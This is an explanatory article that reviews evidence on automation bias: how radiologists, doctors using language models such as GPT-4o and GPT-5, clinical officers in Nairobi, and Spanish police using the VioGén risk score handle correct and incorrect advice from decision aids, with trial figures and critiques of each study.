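On healthy mammograms where the AI displayed false marks, readers did better with the AI than without it. Their median specificity, the share they correctly judged healthy, rose from 21% to 39%. In a case shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a healthy mammogram without AI, but only two did when the AI displayed three false marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The system displayed every region that scored at least 10, so low scores like these may have reassured readers about spots that had worried them.

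The eye-tracking results suggest a less thorough search. When readers looked at cancers the AI had missed, they paused on the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On false marks, pauses shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But the differences are small. The drop in frequency is about one fewer pause in a 30-second reading, which seems too little to explain such a large fall in detection. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because no mark appeared.

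Everyone read without AI first and with AI second, so the results may reflect a change between sessions that AI did not cause. If readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second session, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity would have risen, as happened here. A comparison group that read the cases twice without AI would have tested this. Each main result is also based on only 14 cases, so a single case changes a reader's score by seven percentage points.

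Radiologists can also read more accurately while searching less of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and distinguished the two groups better with help from an approved AI system. With that help, their eyes covered less of the breast, as *Sharper screening* reports, but they spent more time on regions with lesions. Marks seem to direct attention, which helps when they are on the cancer but hurts when it is elsewhere.

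### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Sixteen radiologists read mammograms from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

In the group without AI, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, the software's category determined how many people read it, a form of triage:

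- One radiologist read each examination in categories 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read each examination in category 10, which held 7.2% of the total. The second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region.
- The software flagged the riskiest examinations, just over 1% of the total, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

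Radiologists could see the category from the start but were told to read the images before switching on the marks. Radiologists in both groups could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

Lång and colleagues designed the trial so that the software would influence the radiologists, a bias that other researchers wanted to prevent. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms in categories where they knew cancer was rare, and to miss fewer cancers in category 10, where they knew it was common.

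The trial's results come from two reports. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers what happened at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

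| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and detected 29% more cancers. The researchers mainly wanted to check that less reading did not lead to more interval cancers, and they had set the largest acceptable increase at 20%. Gommers and colleagues found 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its safety standard, but it was too small to test whether AI reduces interval cancers, as the researchers acknowledge in Hall (2026), *Large Mammography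 Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is easy to overinterpret. Sensitivity in the trial was the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were detected at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra cancers detected were probably ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm.

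Early detection can save lives, but detecting a harmless cancer, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is some evidence against overdiagnosis. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that none of the trial's three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

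### How large an effect a real error rate leaves

The Swedish radiologists rejected most of the software's false alarms. Among the first 490 women in the riskiest group, they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. They also recalled 53 of the 354 women without a detected cancer, who are included in the 189. In terms of the earlier formula *e* × *r*, the software's strongest warnings were wrong about 72% of the time, but radiologists followed only 15% of the wrong ones, even though their instructions favoured recall. The true figures may differ slightly, because some women they did not recall may have had cancers that appeared later.

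In the BI-RADS experiment, German and Dutch researchers found far more over-reliance, but their participants had only 50 mammograms to get to know the system. The radiologists in Sweden saw false alarms constantly and learned the outcome when they recalled a woman. Detection increased by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to reading with AI and gained trust in it through this feedback. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument that people need feedback to learn when to rely on an AI.

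Missed cancers are harder to study, because the trial did not have the same mammograms read both with and without AI. A rough calculation can still test whether the Nottingham and Swedish results are compatible. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Transpara put 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening in category 10. Of every 100 cancers that two radiologists would detect without AI, the software would put 10 to 13 in a lower category. In Nottingham, median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed fell by 32 percentage points from 71%, a loss of about 45%. With the same proportional loss in Sweden, radiologists would miss four to six more of the 100 cancers.

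But the AI group detected 129 cancers for every 100 in the group without AI. Even if radiologists in the AI group had missed six because of low scores, they would have detected 35 others. The calculation mixes two different AI products, and it counts cancers in categories 8 and 9 as missed by the AI, although examinations in those categories can still carry marks. It still shows that an AI can make radiologists much more likely to miss the cancers it misses and yet have a large overall benefit.

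The balance is much less favourable at the error rate used in the laboratory. The AI in the Nottingham study missed 35% of the cancers, so a 32-point fall in sensitivity on those would lower sensitivity across all 40 cancers by about 11 points. Readers would need to gain about 17 points on the remaining cancers to offset that loss.

MASAI does not show that AI-supported reading will work equally well elsewhere. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience. The trial covered a single round of screening, so it could not test whether readers gradually get worse at reading mammograms without AI. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could increase if further studies find AI safe.

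### Thresholds, second readers and reading order

Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers may be able to dismiss false marks. However, readings with more marks took longer in their study, with a median of 25 seconds for no marks and 34 seconds for four or more. According to Lång and colleagues, older computer-aided detection, which also marked suspicious spots, raised false positives and costs so much that screening programmes could not justify it. A lower threshold is therefore a reasonable response to omission errors only if readers can still reject most of the marks. The evidence that they can is stronger for experienced radiologists than for beginners, who in the BI-RADS experiment were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

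A good threshold may also become unsuitable later. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that a software update to the AI or the mammography machine can change performance without experienced readers noticing. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tried adjusting the threshold in steps at 12 screening sites and reports that putting the AI into practice was difficult.

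Adding a second reader only for high-risk examinations directs the extra readings to where most of the cancers are. In the first part of MASAI, category 10 contained 7% of the examinations and 85% of the detected cancers. But if the software wrongly assigns a cancer to a low category, only one person reads that examination. Giving the other 36,815 examinations a second reader would have used up almost all of the 36,886 readings that the AI saved.

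The second reader in Sweden was also not independent, because they had seen both the software's category and the first reader's assessment. Some programmes, such as the one studied in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, keep the two readers' assessments separate and send disagreements to a third radiologist. Separate assessments should reduce the chance that both readers make the same mistake, but MASAI did not compare the two arrangements.

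Another proposed control is to have the radiologist read the mammogram before seeing any AI output. Pesapane calls this the cheapest available protection against anchoring on the AI's answer, but an experiment he led found that it made only a small difference. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions, first unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced its output. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. Readers followed the wrong suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases when they saw it afterwards.

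The two rates are not fully comparable, because the first may include mistakes the readers would have made anyway. Still, AI advice can evidently lead a radiologist to abandon an opinion she has already formed. The heatmaps had a much larger effect and cut both rates to about 17% or 18%. Practice may explain part of that drop, since readers were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. Pesapane cautions that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing, because it shows where the AI found something but not why.

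His experiment tested wrong categories, so it provides little evidence about cancers that the AI leaves unmarked. Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's marks could be more useful for those cancers, because the radiologist would search the whole breast before the absence of marks could reassure her. MASAI can't show whether this helps, because every radiologist in the AI group had the same instructions and saw the category before starting. A low category may itself weaken the search. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rarer. Hiding the category until the end of the first reading would remove that influence, while still letting the software use it beforehand to decide how many people read the examination.

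## Doctors who consult a language model

Software such as Transpara scores every mammogram in a screening programme, whether or not the radiologist wants a second opinion. But a doctor using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides whether to consult it and what to type. The model will answer almost any medical question, usually in fluent prose that gives a diagnosis and the reasons for it.

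This makes both parts of the formula *e* × *r* harder to measure. A hospital can test a mammography program on a fixed set of images, but a chatbot's error rate varies with what its user types, as in ChatBench. The reasoning it gives could help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with German doctors who were training in general practice. Most said the decision stayed with them, but three acknowledged a case in which they had been at risk of letting the model's answer influence them strongly.

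### Planted errors after 20 hours of training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested how doctors handle wrong answers in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025 they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

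Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). For each vignette, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Three doctors who didn't know which group an answer came from scored each answer on its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

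| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the average loss on the other three would be twice as large, at 23 points on the reasoning score, or 28 after adjustment. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Among those who did, the loss on a flawed case may have been 33 points or more. In ordinary use the average effect would be smaller, because models usually give wrong answers less than half the time. At an error rate of 10%, a loss of 23 to 28 points on each flawed case would lower a doctor's average by two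 or three points.

The trial can't show how much the training helped, because all 44 doctors had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. It does show that 20 hours of training did not make doctors reliable at catching mistakes, even though the trial's public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. A course can teach doctors to be critical in general without telling them which of six recommendations to doubt, which may be one reason they missed errors. Similarly, Skitka's students obeyed fewer wrong instructions after hearing about commission errors, but still obeyed more than two in six.

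It is also unclear whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice, since no group worked without AI. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites another trial by Qazi's team, in which doctors who used a model after an AI literacy course scored 71.4%, against 42.6% in the comparison group. The cases may have differed, so the two trials' scores aren't directly comparable. But doctors who have taken such a course can evidently gain a great deal from a model's good answers and still be misled when its advice is flawed.

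### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that the effect may have little to do with automation. Exposure to wrong information lowers people's accuracy in general, and doctors might do just as badly after reading the same mistaken opinion from a human colleague. The trial can't rule this out because, according to its registration, it measures automation bias as the difference in scores between the two groups, and any persuasive source of false information would produce that difference. The trial therefore shows over-reliance, but not that doctors favoured the advice because it came from a machine.

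Two more groups would show whether doctors are swayed more by a machine's errors than by a person's. Both would read the same recommendations as before, one group with the planted errors and one without, but the researchers would attribute the text to an experienced colleague. If the errors again lowered scores by about 14 points, the problem would be wrong advice in general, whereas a much smaller drop would mean that doctors give extra weight to advice from a machine. The experiment would need more participants than the original. The first trial's estimate of 14 points has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, so with 44 doctors for each kind of source, the difference between the two drops would have a margin of about eight. A fifth group without any advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

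The remedy depends on why the doctor followed a wrong answer. If doctors trust machines too readily, teaching them how models fail should help. If they struggle to reject a plausible opinion from anyone, they need evidence from a source other than the model, such as another test or a second doctor who hasn't seen its recommendation.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also propose a scheme with four zones, based on how accurate the AI is relative to the doctor and whether their errors are complementary, meaning made on different patients. The overlap model described earlier suggests why both matter. A doctor can improve on a more accurate AI only if she gets some cases right that it gets wrong, and can recognise which ones they are. If they make errors on the same patients, her review adds little but delay. A less accurate AI can still provide a useful second opinion if its mistakes differ from hers.

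The planted errors can't show which zone ChatGPT-4o belongs in, because the researchers chose where the advice went wrong. A Spanish experiment came closer to measuring shared errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctors never saw.

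When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who could see it put a matching diagnosis first, as did 38.8% of those who could not see it. Because doctors often made the same mistakes without the assistant, counting every match as over-reliance would greatly exaggerate its influence. The 17-point difference may be the effect of seeing the suggestion, but with so few consultations it could also be due to chance. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The benefit would probably be smaller in a real clinic, because the doctors without the assistant had no reference sources to consult. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

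### A warning on each case

After general training, doctors still have to work out which answers are wrong, so the Pakistani team next tried to point them out. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training each evaluated six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case.

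The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The score covers all six cases, so if the warnings made no difference to the three with sound advice, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. This is promising for a measure that is so easy to add, but a gain at the lower end of the range would be small. The researchers introduced both warnings at once, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems more likely to account for the gain, because knowing that a model is right 80% of the time gives a doctor no reason to doubt one case more than another.

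Lahore University of Management Sciences explains in the trial's registration how the software chooses the colour. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The software takes the average of the three ratings and compares it with *b*, ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests:

- Red means that the average is below *b*.
- Orange means that it is above *b* but below 100%.
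- Green means that all three models are 100% confident. A standard safety warning stays on the screen even then.

Suppose that *b* is 80%. If the models rate a wrong recommendation at 60%, 75% and 90%, the average is 75% and the light is red. But if two models rate it at 100%, the light is red only if the third rates it below 40%, because each model counts for only a third of the average. If all three make the same mistake and rate it at 95%, the light is orange. Many correct recommendations will also get an orange light, because green requires a rating of 100% from every model.

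Asking three models catches more errors than asking one only if they don't all miss the same ones. If each model misses a given kind of error 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss it in 20% of cases, and the extra models add nothing. Models trained on much the same medical literature are likely to share some misconceptions. The panel is also less independent because it includes GPT-5.1, the model whose advice it is checking.

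The planted errors probably made the task easier than it would be in practice, because GPT-5.1 was judging mistakes that the researchers had written rather than its own. A model may well rate its own wrong diagnosis highly, and other models may have produced the same diagnosis for the same reasons. A fairer test would use cases that ChatGPT gets wrong. It would also report the flawed and sound cases separately, because a red light on a correct recommendation could make a doctor reject it.

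Despite those weaknesses, a signal that varies by case has an advantage over telling doctors to be sceptical. In the worked example at the start, general suspicion made the doctor reject so much good advice that she did barely better than she would have alone. A traffic light can in principle reduce *r* for wrong answers without reducing it for right ones, as long as the confidence ratings are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the recommendations are right.

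### Explanations as a check

A language model can also explain its answer, which in theory lets the doctor check its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different forms of explanation. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. A second group received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation. A third received a differential diagnosis, which ranked five possibilities and briefly justified each. The fourth received a "chain of thought", which set out the reasoning step by step before reaching one diagnosis.

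| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over doctors without AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges are separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was large enough to distinguish from chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

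Their figures only partly support this. Doctors followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the full reasoning, which is no better than when they saw hardly any. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94% of the time if the explanation was faulty and 91% if it was sound. If doctors had been checking the argument closely, faulty explanations should have made them more hesitant. The benefit seems to come largely from doctors accepting more of the right answers and from GPT-4 giving more right answers when it had to reason in steps. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared in an analysis restricted to cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, but it remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct.

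The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. If so, the list works against the purpose of a differential diagnosis, which is to keep doctors from settling on one answer too early. But the list's first choice was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for step-by-step reasoning, and doctors might have got some of those cases wrong by themselves.

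Other evidence also suggests that explanations are an unreliable safeguard against over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues themselves note that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, so a doctor who checks the explanation may not be checking the actual basis for the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when it came with an explanation.

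### Right answers that doctors do not use

Doctors could lose accuracy by accepting too much in the experiments with planted errors, but they lose more by not using the model's answers when researchers don't alter them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use conventional sources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference site, and half could also use GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

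Part of that gap may come from how the doctors prompted the model. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the case together with the questions. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had never used the chatbot, had used it only once, or used it less than once a month. As in ChatBench, some doctors may never have seen the answer the model could have given. The 92% is also imprecise because it comes from three runs through six cases.

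GPT-4 may be more helpful for decisions about treatment and further testing. NEJM Clinician summarises a later trial with 92 doctors and five complex cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 did significantly better than those who had only conventional sources.

Bentegeac and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases with 97 participants, mostly nephrologists in France. They showed every doctor in the AI group the same prepared suggestion, so no one had to prompt the model. They also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors and the AI followed a structured procedure for working on a case together. The three trials scored answers differently, so figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

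| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% (two procedures) | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Presenting the advice better seems to help, but doctors with AI did not match the AI alone in any of these trials, so none achieved complementarity. The kidney trial shows where accuracy was lost, because doctors in the AI group answered before and after seeing the suggestion. In 178 instances the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor switched to a right answer in 85 of these and stayed wrong in 93. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

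That last figure makes over-reliance look rarer than it was, because the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 agreed and so could not mislead anyone. Still, the doctors missed 93 corrections and made only one new mistake, which is nearly the opposite of what happened in Pakistan. The errors in the kidney trial were the model's own, whereas Qazi and colleagues had designed theirs to be subtle. Doctors in the kidney trial also had to commit to an answer first, which would protect them from wrong suggestions and might make them slower to accept right ones.

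Asking doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may also have made that answer less accurate. Doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw any advice, compared with 37.2% in the group that never received any. This could be chance, or they may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise. If they did put in less effort, requiring doctors to decide before consulting the AI would protect them less than it appears to, because their first decision would no longer be their best.

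### Trials in real clinics

Vignettes contain the relevant facts and usually have one right answer, whereas in a clinic the doctor has to find the facts, and a mistake can hurt someone. Three studies published in 2026 examined the use of language models in ordinary care.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw the specialist and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and their consultations became 29% shorter. To check for copying, Tao and colleagues used a computer analysis, which could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a report from those of doctors who hadn't. They treat this as strong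 evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence about how doctors handle wrong advice, because if most reports were right, doctors who believed all of them would write much the same notes as doctors who reached the same conclusions independently.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) directly examined wrong advice given to staff at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda had added a button to its medical records system that sent the notes from a visit to GPT-4o and returned comments. Most of Penda's staff are clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. For the study, local doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which staff had pressed the button.

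The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the responses (7.8%). Clinicians adopted 67 of these (58%) at least in part, but acted on only about 22% of the advice that would have made a patient safer. Because good advice was much more common, it still reduced a risk in 118 visits, and follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful recommendations.

Much of the difference between these figures may come from clinicians leaving their notes unchanged, rather than from being drawn to bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to object to something already in the clinician's notes, such as an unsuitable drug. Clinicians who left the notes alone counted as following that advice. To follow good advice, they had to change the plan, and in 62% of all visits they changed nothing. The review also had no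 comparison group, and the experts' judgements of harm were partly subjective.

Penda later changed the tool to check the notes automatically and display a green, yellow or red signal. Before that, clinicians had to press a button to consult it, and they did so in fewer than half of visits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credited the tool, saying that on any other day she would have missed the sign and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

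Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the automatic version in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have a modest benefit, but the trial doesn't establish one. Reviewers found that clinicians with the tool recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, and attributed no serious harm to it.

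The better plans may not have changed outcomes much because about 98% of patients did well in either group. Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts recruited by Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings, and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those responses were to sound advice, since only 82 alerts were rated below "mostly safe".

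## Risk scores for police in Spain and a judge in Wisconsin

Clinicians in Nairobi left much of their software's sound advice unused, whereas critics of the Spanish police worry that officers accept their software's advice too readily. Officers use a program called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again, and they reportedly keep the risk level it assigns in about 95% of cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge who had a similar aid for bail decisions went against its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases.

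Both aids are fixed formulas applied to a short list of facts about a case, not language models, and they leave the decision to an official. A rate of agreement isn't enough to show that the judge thought independently or that the police did not.

### How VioGén turns answers into protection

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer interviews her, looks for other evidence, and fills in a form with 35 risk indicators. These cover the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances, according to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an assessment by a team in Valencia. One question is whether the woman has told the man in the last six months that she means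 to leave him.

The program gives each answer a preset weight and adds up the results, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a report by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology. The ministry keeps the weights secret. Until 2025 the total put each woman at one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Officers could raise the level if they knew something the form left out, but they could not lower it.

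The level determines what the police do next. The table shows the main measures in the current protocol, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which removed the negligible level. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Later reassessments due within | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | Safety advice, emergency numbers, contact by phone or in person |
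| Medium | 30 days | Occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's school |
| High | 7 days | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request for an electronic tag |
| Extreme | 72 hours | Permanent guard for her, intensive monitoring of him |

Human judgement affects the score before any officer decides whether to accept it. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every question calls for interpretation, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. The woman being interviewed may also withhold information. A woman called Luz repeatedly received a low rating because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation republished by The Star. Her level rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer. VioGén's error rate therefore depends partly on the interview.

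### How well the levels predict further violence

In two published tests, researchers followed women after an assessment and counted new reports to the police. Martínez Garay re-analyses the smaller test, from 2016. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* reports the larger one, of the form's fourth version.

| | 407 cases over 3 months | 7,147 cases over 320 days |
|---|---|---|
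| Cases with a new report | 4.9% | 14.3% |
| Share of those that the form had flagged (sensitivity) | 85% | 79% |
| Share of other cases it had not flagged (specificity) | 54% | 35% |
| Flagged cases with a new report | 8.6% | 17% |
| Unflagged cases without one | 98.5% | 91% |

The sensitivity figures look better than they are. The smaller test counted a woman as flagged at any risk level above negligible, and only 39 of the 407 women were rated medium or higher. Many of the correctly flagged women probably received little more than advice and phone calls.

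In the larger test, 91% of unflagged women made no new report, but predicting no new report for every woman would have been right 86% of the time. Another measure, the AUC, is the chance that a woman who suffers further violence has a higher score than a woman who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The AUC was 0.62 in the larger test, while AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2017 study with values between 0.658 and 0.8. VioGén therefore separates the two groups better than chance, but only moderately well.

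The ministry's figures, reported in the Times investigation, are consistent with this. About 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% at the low level reported further harm. The 14% figure is almost the same as the average for all women in the larger test, although the periods differ. A woman told her risk is "low" is unlikely to take that to mean "about average for women who report violence".

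High risk levels are unreliable in the other direction. Martínez Garay notes that many women rated at high or extreme risk are not attacked later. This may partly be because police protection works, and when it prevents an attack, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The designers also accepted many false alarms so that fewer women in danger would go without protection.

The Times also analysed judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners had killed them after an assessment, and found that 55 had been assessed as negligible or low risk. (In all, 247 women had been killed after an assessment since 2007, but the ministry declined to disclose their risk levels, so some later accounts are wrong to give the figure as 55 of 247.) The ministry objected that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

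The 55 women make up 56% of those killed. In 2024, about 83% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, so women at the higher levels were nearly four times as likely to be killed as those at the lowest two. This comparison is rough because the killings happened in earlier years and a woman's level changes over time. It suggests that the levels give some information about the risk of being killed, but not enough for police to treat "low" as safe.

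No score could identify most of these women without flagging a great many others. According to the ministry, about three in every 10,000 women assessed were later killed. If a much better tool placed 80% of them in the riskiest 5%, it would flag 500 of every 10,000 women, and only two or three of those 500 would be killed without protection. The police would have to guard about 200 women for each one who would otherwise be killed.

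### Reading the 95% figure

AlgorithmWatch and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* both trace the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave the Times a similar number ten years later, but it's unclear whether anyone had measured it again. Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that the algorithm in effect decides how much protection each woman receives.

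That may be true, but 95% agreement is not enough to prove it. Over-reliance depends on *r*, the share of wrong scores that officers keep, whereas the 95% covers right and wrong scores together. Suppose 5% of scores are too low. If officers changed only those scores, they would agree with the system 95% of the time, and *r* would be zero. If they changed the same number of scores at random, agreement would still be 95%, but *r* would be 95%. If 20% of scores are too low, officers who changed 5% of all scores could correct at most a quarter of the wrong ones, so *r* would be at least 75%.

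The rule against lowering a level also inflates the recorded rate of agreement. An officer who thinks a level is too high has to keep it and is then counted as agreeing.

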